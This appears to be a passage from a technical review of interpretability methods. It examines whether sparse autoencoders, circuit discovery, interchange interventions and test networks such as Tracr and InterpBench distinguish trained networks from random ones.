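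When a language model predicted where a latent would be active, the median score was higher for the shuffled network, because so many of its latents responded to a single token. Among the other latents, the trained network scored higher. When the language model predicted which next words a latent would make more likely, it was right 74% of the time for the median latent of the trained network and 50% of the time, the same as guessing, for that of the shuffled one. The score based on activity alone therefore had the same weakness in these small networks that Heap and colleagues later found in Pythia.

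In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used models trained on lists of moves from chess and Othello games. The lists don't state where the pieces are, but the models infer this to predict legal moves. For chess, the researchers listed 768 possible facts about the board, one for each type and colour of piece on each square.

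The first score, coverage, is the highest F1 that any latent reaches for each fact, averaged over all the facts. A latent's F1 is high only if it is active in most of the positions where the fact holds and few of the others. The second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the whole position can be recovered from latents that are right at least 95% of the time.

The best SAE on the trained chess model had a reconstruction score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 on a copy with random weights. For Othello, the scores were 0.95 and 0.08. Coverage was also higher on the trained models, at 0.48 compared with 0.11 for chess and 0.52 compared with 0.27 for Othello. Linear probes on the trained models scored 0.98 or 0.99 on every measure, so the SAEs missed some of the information that the probes could recover.

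Heap and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the data. In text, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own word, so the sparse structure of the input already matches what people find meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare and doesn't appear in the list of moves.

The choice of score probably matters at least as much. Under auto-interpretability, any description that fits a latent counts, whereas Karvonen and colleagues decided in advance what the latents should detect. A latent that responds to "Nf3", the notation for a knight moving to f3, would be easy to explain but would be a poor detector of whether a knight is still on f3 many moves later. Scoring the random chess model for auto-interpretability would show how much of the contrast comes from the data and how much from the score.

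### Randomising the autoencoder

A different experiment keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. It tests whether a good score shows that the SAE found the network's own features, so it can't show what training added to the network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents with about 20 active, to match the number of features in the data and how many were active at once.

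When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which chooses the most active latents across a whole batch of examples, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, ordinary TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as is typical in language models, explained variance was about 71%. Three types found 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and TopK found 43%.

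An SAE can explain so much variance with the wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, which accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Choosing 20 directions in turn, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, would account for about 90%. An SAE has to choose all its latents at once, so it does worse, but it can still score 67% without the true features.

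Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding part of each SAE at random values. They fixed either the decoder or the encoder. In a third version, they let the decoder's directions move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
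|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a probe limited to one or five latents in recognising an attribute such as a person's profession. To test editing, researchers swap latent values between cities such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" and check whether the model changes the country but not the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues also report auto-interpretability scores of 0.87 for a partly random SAE and 0.90 for a fully trained one.

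The paper's conclusion that partly random SAEs match fully trained ones is too strong. The closest results for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different SAEs, neither of which was close on both tests. Across all the models and layers, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

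The SAEs with restricted decoders also learned a good deal. Their encoders were trained without restriction, and the encoder determines when a latent is active, which is all that auto-interpretability measures. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The restriction also still allows the decoder to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

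Tightening the limit to 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31. The editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the single-latent probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. This is better evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' main point, that a good score doesn't require directions close to the network's own. TopK's success on artificial data doesn't weaken that point, since partly random TopK SAEs also stayed competitive on Gemma.

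### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test in SAEBench, the most widely used SAE benchmark, five times on the same SAE to calculate how far apart two single scores must be to count as different. The threshold was 0.035 for single-latent probing and 0.016 for auto-interpretability. By this rough guide, probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72 are indistinguishable, but auto-interpretability scores of 0.87 and 0.90 count as different.

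Two of the tests have worse problems. Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether other probes still work. Spurious Correlation Removal switches off latents to remove a bias from a probe, such as the gender bias a probe learns from examples where all the doctors are men. When Chanin switched off 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAE trained, which would wrongly suggest that training makes an SAE worse.

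He also used artificial data with 16,384 known features. With the standard setting of ten latents, Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation scores were almost uncorrelated with how well the SAEs had recovered the features.

Probing did much better, and its scores rose with the quality of the SAE. With 16 latents, though, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features, even when its directions matched the true ones only moderately well. The most reliable test was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin couldn't check auto-interpretability in this way because artificial features have no text to explain, and nobody has known answers for that score like the ones that revealed problems with the other two.

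### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE uncovered the features that a network uses, retraining the SAE from a different random start should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

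Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common.

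Many of the unshared latents were easy to explain, though shared latents scored higher on average. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A good explanation therefore doesn't show that a latent belongs to a unique list of the network's features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations.

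The shared latents are also evidence against the idea that SAEs barely move from their random starting points. If two latents start in unrelated directions and move towards the same feature, but each keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its start, they end up with a similarity of only about 0.36 to each other. To reach 0.7, each one's similarity to its start has to fall to about 0.55. A large minority of latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs must have moved roughly that far.

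Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same trained network may share fewer than half their latents, so finding that an SAE on a trained network shares few latents with one on a random network would be weak evidence that the networks differ.

### Is the autoencoder right about random networks?

Heap and colleagues themselves raise a defence of SAEs. A random network still performs a simple computation. It passes on the structure of its input, perhaps sharpening it, and an SAE may describe this correctly. Good scores on a random network would then not be a failure, just as an accurate estimate of the network's average output would not be.

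The defence is right about the activations. The latent for "lat" was active on that fragment, 28 layers into a random network, and the SAEs reconstructed the random networks' activations well. When Heap and colleagues removed the consistent link between tokens and vectors, the scores dropped to near chance, so the method doesn't produce convincing explanations for everything it is given.

A list of single tokens is weaker as a claim about the network's computation. A random block also mixes in information about neighbouring words, which is why probes for parts of speech do better on a random layer than on the embeddings alone, and the list leaves this out. Much of the list could probably come from the text without running the network. To test this, researchers could train one SAE on the embeddings and another on a late layer of the same random network, then check whether their latents are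 active on the same words. If they are, the second SAE describes little of what the network's layers do.

The next-word test in the one-layer experiment is more direct evidence. An explanation that describes what the network does should help predict a latent's effect on the output. The explanations did so for the trained network but were no better than guessing for the shuffled one. An explanation can therefore correctly describe when a latent is active in a random network but give no information about its effect on the output.

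## Can circuits and causal explanations be found in random networks?

Researchers have found circuits in networks with random weights and have matched such networks to algorithms. Some of these networks happen to perform the task being explained, so an explanation of how they do it may be correct even though the networks have learned nothing. Others can't do the task, and the computation comes from the search for an explanation instead of the network.

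### Activation patching and circuit discovery

Activation patching tests whether a component of a network affects its answer. Researchers run the network on two inputs with different correct answers, copy the component's activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a common test case for language models. After "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the key to", the model should write "Anna". If Anna gives the key instead, it should write "Tom". Suppose the model scores "Anna" 3 points above "Tom" for the first sentence and 3 points below for the second. Researchers then copy the activations of one attention head, a unit that moves information between words, from the second run into the first, and Anna's lead falls from 3 points to 1. That head accounts for 2 of the 6 points between the two runs.

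Patching requires a separate run for each component, so many methods estimate the effects instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses one called EAP-IG, which applies Integrated Gradients to a network's components instead of an image's pixels.

To get a circuit, researchers keep the highest-scoring components and ablate the rest, for example by setting them to zero or to their average value. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the lead of "Anna" over "Tom". If M is the whole model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the model with everything ablated, then

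faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit scores 1. Researchers also calculate the same fraction with only the circuit ablated, which should give 0 if nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) came close to both scores with about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They picked the neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each sentence type and tested them on 40 other pairs.

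Faithfulness has the same form as the loss-recovered score for SAEs, and it means little for most random networks for the same reason. To find a convincing circuit, researchers need either a random network that happens to perform the task or a test that doesn't depend on how the whole network normally behaves.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four objects, split into a left pair and a right pair. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches (L), then whether the right pair matches (R), and answers "yes" if L and R are the same.

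In the input (a, a, b, c), only the left pair matches, and in (d, e, f, f), only the right pair does, so the answer to both is "no". If the algorithm runs on the first input but uses the value of L from the second, L and R are both false and the answer becomes "yes". If the network follows this algorithm, moving the activations that hold L from the second run into the first should also produce "yes".

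Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%.

A network may spread L over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds L + R and another holds L − R, where L and R are each 1 if their pair matches and 0 if it doesn't. The neurons hold (1, 1) for the first input and (1, −1) for the second. Swapping the first neuron's value changes nothing, because it is 1 for both inputs. L is half the sum of the two neurons' values, and R is half their difference. Researchers can therefore compute L and R from the neurons, replace the first input's L with the second's, and convert back. The neurons then hold (0, 0), as they would for an input where neither pair matches.

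This conversion is a linear map. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns such a map by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map doesn't have to be linear. They prove that, if it can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

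- The possible inputs are countable, which means that they could all go in a numbered list, as all strings of text could.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
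- The network solves the task.

The map in the proof is like an enormous lookup table. The inputs are countable, so the swaps can produce only countably many states. But uncountably many settings of a layer's activations lead to any given answer, so the map can always send a swapped state to an unused setting that gives the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples.

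Transformers with random weights satisfy the second condition with probability 1 if the arithmetic is exact. But almost all random networks fail the last condition, so the evidence about random networks comes from experiments.

In the task with four objects, Sutter and colleagues used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% when the network's weights were random. For IOI, they used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The IIA was 100% for random models of every size, but lower for the fully trained versions of the two smallest, which never learned the task.

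A likely explanation is that the map itself computes the right name. A random transformer's activations still contain the names and their order, so a flexible map can use them to generate new activations that make the later layers produce the right name. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, the IIA was low, which suggests that the map had memorised how to produce particular names.

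A flexible map failed to match one of the algorithms for the four objects, even in a trained network. This algorithm copies the first object and works out the answer from that copy in a single step, and its IIA stayed near 50%. Further experiments suggested that the network kept the first object's identity but that the map wasn't powerful enough to use it. So the theorem alone doesn't determine what a map can match in practice, because the map's size and training also matter.

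### What a linear map restores

Some of the differences between networks reappear when the map is linear. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a flexible eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) throughout training, although the model only began to learn the indirect object identification (IOI) task after about 3,000 steps. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end of training.

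Linear maps also show where in the network a variable is easy to find. In the trained network for the four objects, the IIA for the algorithm that computes L and R was much lower in the third layer than in the first when the map was linear, but nearly perfect in every layer when the map was flexible.

But using a linear map assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so a test restricted to the wrong kind of map could miss a real mechanism. Researchers who allow more flexible maps must decide how much flexibility is too much, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do that.

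Even when the map is linear, part of a good result can come from the map rather than the network. The linear map's IIA on Pythia was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, and earlier studies with linear maps sometimes found above-chance results on random models. A linear map of this kind for 1,024 activations has about 524,000 adjustable numbers, although only those that determine the swapped directions affect the result. A good linear result is therefore more convincing if the same search fails on a random copy of the network.

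### Many explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) searched networks small enough to check every possibility. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep.

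The researchers found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. Each circuit had 536 valid sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543. Starting from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to place the algorithms' variables in the network with perfect IIA.

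As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had only one placement. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, a neuron receives signals from two others. The first signal is on unless both inputs are true (NAND), and the second is on only if both inputs are false (NOR). They count "either signal is on" and "the first signal is on" as different labels for the receiving neuron. The two labels differ only when the first signal is off and the second is on, which can't happen because the inputs would have to be both true and both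 false at once. Similarly, two of the algorithms they found in that network use the same neurons and only swap the meanings of on and off.

Other differences are real. For example, two neurons in the first layer of the same network both track whether at least one input is true, so an algorithm that needs this information can use either. There may then be no single answer to which neuron the network uses.

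Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for random networks that happened to compute a logic gate without any training, though they don't give a count. Unlike these networks, the random Pythia models can't do the task they were tested on, IOI. When a random network does compute a gate, a circuit may correctly describe how. The result shows that finding a circuit isn't evidence of training, and that untrained networks can also have several explanations.

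It is unclear how far these results apply to large models, where nobody can check every circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained one larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which had only three neurons each. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Subnetworks in random weights

Large random networks contain useful subnetworks because there are many ways to choose one. Suppose we want a connection of strength 0.37 and have 20 random connections side by side, with strengths between −1 and 1. There are about a million ways to keep some and remove the rest, and each gives a different total strength. The closest total is typically within about 0.00001 of 0.37. With enough spare neurons, the same method can approximate every connection of a smaller network.

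In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues found a subnetwork inside a random image classifier that matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. They selected which weights to keep without changing any of their values.

Choosing the weights is a kind of training because labelled images guide the choice. A circuit search that learns which components to keep could also act as training and produce a behaviour that the full network doesn't have. Comparing the circuit's answers with the full network's would reveal this, but measuring the circuit's accuracy on the task would not.

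Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embeddings and output weights and left the transformer blocks random. These models could still learn tasks such as adding decimal numbers and checking whether brackets balance. The random blocks perform part of the computation, and the trained embeddings learn to use it. A circuit in these blocks could therefore be part of a real mechanism even though training never changed it, so random blocks are a fair example of a network with no mechanism to find only if the whole model can't do the task.

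### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Another kind of control keeps the trained network and picks its components at random. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of this kind. One checks whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, and another checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random one. They also proposed stricter tests, such as checking whether every part of the circuit is necessary. Circuits built into a network by hand did well, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

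If a circuit outperforms randomly chosen circuits, the choice of components matters. This test is fairly easy to pass, because most random selections probably break the model, and passing it can't show that training created the mechanism or that no other circuit would do as well.

Li and Subramani add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that it has mostly the same components from one example of a task to the next, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples.

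When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to their task. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of the circuit for a single example. Removing it usually did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 5.4 points more when using another method, RelP.

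The circuits are so similar because most of them consist largely of the same MLP blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components, so a circuit with a tenth of the components includes most of the MLP blocks, whatever the task. This also leaves few MLP blocks for building a comparable random set.

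The result was the opposite for single neurons, where removing a task's own neurons damaged that task far more than removing another task's neurons. But a task's circuit typically covered only about 4% of the circuit for a single example.

A network can evidently produce a consistent "circuit" for a task it can't do, so consistency isn't a sign of learning, either. Li and Subramani followed the language model OLMo-2-1B through its initial training and found that its circuits were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens and became less so afterwards. The model's accuracy was near chance for most of training.

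### Which examples, and which comparison?

The circuit researchers find also depends on the examples they use. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. Yet a single circuit found from the mixed examples scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the separate circuits on their own tasks. Its faithfulness score would not have shown a researcher that the examples mixed two tasks.

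A circuit found on one variant of a task can also fail on another. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants, such as IOI sentences with two people and with three. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 pairs, just one did in 86, and neither did in 7. They suggest grouping examples by which parts of the model seem to matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group.

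The measured similarity between circuits also depends on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Circuits from two versions of a model shared most of their top ten attention heads but few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than chance. Even the overlap in heads fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. If 40 heads have the same score, a fixed rule picks the same ten every time, while two random picks of ten share only 2.5 heads on average.

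One of their results does support a specific mechanism. The circuits for proofs that combined several rules included components that were missing from the circuits for the separate rules. In a model with sparse weights, removing those components made the model worse at the combined proofs but left its accuracy on the separate rules largely intact.

### Do interventions solve the problem with probes?

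Unlike a probe, a successful intervention shows that the output depends on the activations that were swapped. But the map between a network and an algorithm can be flexible enough to produce a match by itself, just as a large probe can learn a task by itself. Researchers also have to choose the algorithm, the examples and the size of the circuit, and a good score doesn't show that these choices were right.

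*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why an explanation may not be unique. With probes, the problem is mainly underspecification, where many explanations fit the same data. Limiting how flexible the explanations can be helps with this. With causal methods, it is mainly overdetermination, where several parts of a network could each produce the behaviour. Addressing this takes more varied interventions, such as removing two possible pathways both separately and together, because one may take over when the other is gone.

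Makelov and colleagues argued that the swap in an interchange intervention can create an "interpretability illusion" by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The output changes as predicted, but the explanation is wrong about how the network usually works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may come from how Makelov and colleagues evaluated the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the explanation still lets people predict and control the model.

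That is a good defence if the goal is control. Someone who wants to change an answer can test whether an intervention works on new inputs and whether it has side effects, and it may not matter that another intervention would work too. The defence is weaker for a safety argument that depends on having found the only way a model produces a behaviour, because if a second pathway exists, removing the first may not stop the behaviour.

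Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that explanations needn't be unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But this comparison applies only to explanations that make the same predictions about new cases. The flexible map for IOI failed on new names, so it wasn't an equally good description of the same mechanism.

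## Do tools that succeed where the answer is known succeed elsewhere?

A tool that finds the right answer in a network built for testing often does worse on a slightly more natural one. Researchers need test networks because nobody knows the full mechanism of an ordinary trained model, so they can't check an explanation of one against the truth. To make a test network, they can compile a program into weights by hand, train a toy network small enough to analyse completely, or train a full-sized model to have a chosen behaviour. Researchers are less sure of the right answer when the test network is more like an ordinary model.

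### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler, also called Tracr, that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position in the text separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do. The other selects some positions and averages the values there, as an attention head does.

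One example program calculates, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the first instruction marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, ½, ⅓, ½.

Tracr first draws a graph of the program's operations and works out every value that each variable could take. It then replaces each operation with an MLP or attention block from a hand-written library. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers, joins them up and writes out the weight matrices. The correct explanation of the resulting network is known because it is the program that Tracr started from.

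A compiled network is much tidier than a trained one. Each variable has its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, and nothing else uses them. In the example, the stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the final share, so a probe for "is this letter an x?" needs to read only one number. Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero.

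Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more natural by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix and left all the other weights unchanged. Six dimensions were enough for the "x" program. With eight, the matrix mostly kept separate directions for the variables the program needs, dropped the letters it ignores, and stored the positions in overlapping directions.

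A small amount of training, used to compress a compiled network that sorts numbers, changed how the network worked. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original uses a separate direction for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seems to use a single direction and encode the position by how far along it the activation lies. Researchers who still used the original program as the answer key would mark down a tool that correctly described this. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating a test on compiled networks as a minimum bar, not as proof that a tool works.

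### Training a known circuit into a network

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 86 small transformers that implement known programs but whose weights come from training. Most of the programs come from Tracr, and one is a simplified circuit for IOI, the "Anna" and "Tom" task.

The method trains the transformer with interchange interventions, which the last section described as a test. The researchers assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer, make the same swap in both, and train the transformer to give the same answer as the program.

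A network could pass every swap of its assigned components while a component with no assigned step also affects the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the unassigned components too and penalise any change in the answer, which they call the strict version. They trained their 16 main networks until the networks passed both kinds of swap every time on the validation data.

To see how natural the networks are, they compared them with networks that had learned the same tasks by ordinary training:

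| Compared with ordinary training | Compiled by Tracr | Circuit trained in, strict | Circuit trained in, not strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in the distribution of weights (0 is identical) | 6.87 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of accuracy after circuit discovery | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The first row is for one matrix in networks that learned the "x" task. For the second row, which covers five tasks, the researchers ran ACDC, a circuit-discovery method, at several settings, removed the components it rejected, and measured how well the rest of the network worked.

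By both measures, the trained networks are much closer to ordinary ones than the compiled networks are. But the distribution of weights is a weak test of realism, because shuffling the entries of a trained matrix would destroy what it had learned without changing the distribution. The non-strict networks, which don't reliably keep the computation inside the intended circuit, scored slightly better than the strict ones on both measures, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to mean much.

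The known answer also depends on how one tests it. When the researchers swapped the activations of a component outside the circuit, or replaced them with their average, the output rarely changed. But in a network that compares how many brackets have opened and closed, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Such a component can supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on. A tool that works by zeroing components would include it in the circuit, and the benchmark would count this as a mistake.

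Gupta and colleagues then compared five ways of finding circuits. ACDC goes through the connections one by one and drops those whose removal has little effect. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, and EAP-IG does the same with Integrated Gradients. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a real connection above a false one.

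ACDC clearly beat EAP and the usual form of subnetwork probing. It also beat a version of subnetwork probing that selects connections instead of components (p = 0.028), but the advantage is tiny, since a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat one of that version's scores only about 54% of the time. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equal.

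The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect accuracy. This puts methods that use gradients, such as EAP, at a disadvantage. A language model never predicts every word correctly, so its gradients don't get that small and EAP may do better on it. ACDC usually did at least as well on Tracr's compiled networks as on the trained ones, so a test on compiled networks alone would have made it look better than it is.

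### Superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) built the best-known toy network for *Toy Models of Superposition*. It has to squeeze a list of features, x, into a shorter list of numbers and then recover it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The researchers generate the features themselves, so they know what each direction in the network should represent. The network has only two numbers in which to store five features, and its best strategy depends on how often the features are zero. If they are never zero, the network stores the two most important ones and drops the other three. If each is zero 90% of the time, it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

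Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature of size 1 produces a false signal of cos 72°, or 0.31, for each neighbour. A negative offset b can remove this signal. The false signal for the two corners further away is −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. Errors remain when several features are active together, which is rare if the features are sparse.

The general idea of superposition has held up fairly well. The squeezed Tracr networks, which carry out programs with several steps, also stored variables in overlapping directions. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) reported in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that the early layers of Pythia language models represent many features through sparse combinations of neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. But they also found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to a single feature.

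The success of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supports the toy model less than it once seemed to, because SAE latents are about as easy to explain in random transformers as in trained ones. The exact shapes found in the toy model, such as the pentagon, are hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its features. The toy model also assumes that each feature is one direction, which, as noted earlier, isn't always true of language models.

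The toy network also differs from an ordinary one in that it only has to store and recover features, so a tool could succeed on it without being able to explain any computation.

### Two ways to add

Modular addition does require computation. The network has to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, such as 113. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) didn't know in advance how the network did this, and worked it out by analysing a one-layer transformer.

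The network places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and does this for several frequencies w. For inputs a and b, it combines their sines and cosines to get those of w(a + b). It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is correct. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can solve the task in a different way. They call the two algorithms the Clock and the Pizza. On a clock face, the Clock adds the angles of 9 and 5 to get 14, which is 2 o'clock. The Pizza takes the point halfway between 9 and 5, which lies towards 7 o'clock. For 11 and 3, which also add up to 14, the halfway point lies towards 1 o'clock. Since 1 and 7 are on the same line through the centre, the network can read the answer from the line.

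The Pizza fails for 10 and 4 because they are opposite each other on the circle, so their halfway point is the centre, which is on every line. The network therefore needs other frequencies, at which the two numbers are not opposite. Researchers can tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle, as it does in the Pizza but not in the Clock.

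Both algorithms place numbers on circles, so a researcher who found the circles could wrongly assume that the network used the Clock. Small changes to the architecture can determine which algorithm a network learns, and some networks use both. A complete explanation of one toy network may therefore be wrong for another trained on the same task.

The circles also appear in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and seem to add with a form of the Clock. The straight line makes sense because ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, has to keep track of the size of the result. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths, one for the approximate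 size of the sum and another for its last digit. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10. Studying the toy network gave researchers a good idea of what to look for but didn't reveal the whole mechanism.

### From toy networks to a language model

Parameter decomposition has gone from toy networks to a small language model in little more than a year. It divides a network's weights into parts so that each input needs only a few. In the first version, each part took as much memory as the whole network, which was too much, and users had to set in advance how many parts an input would use.

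Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

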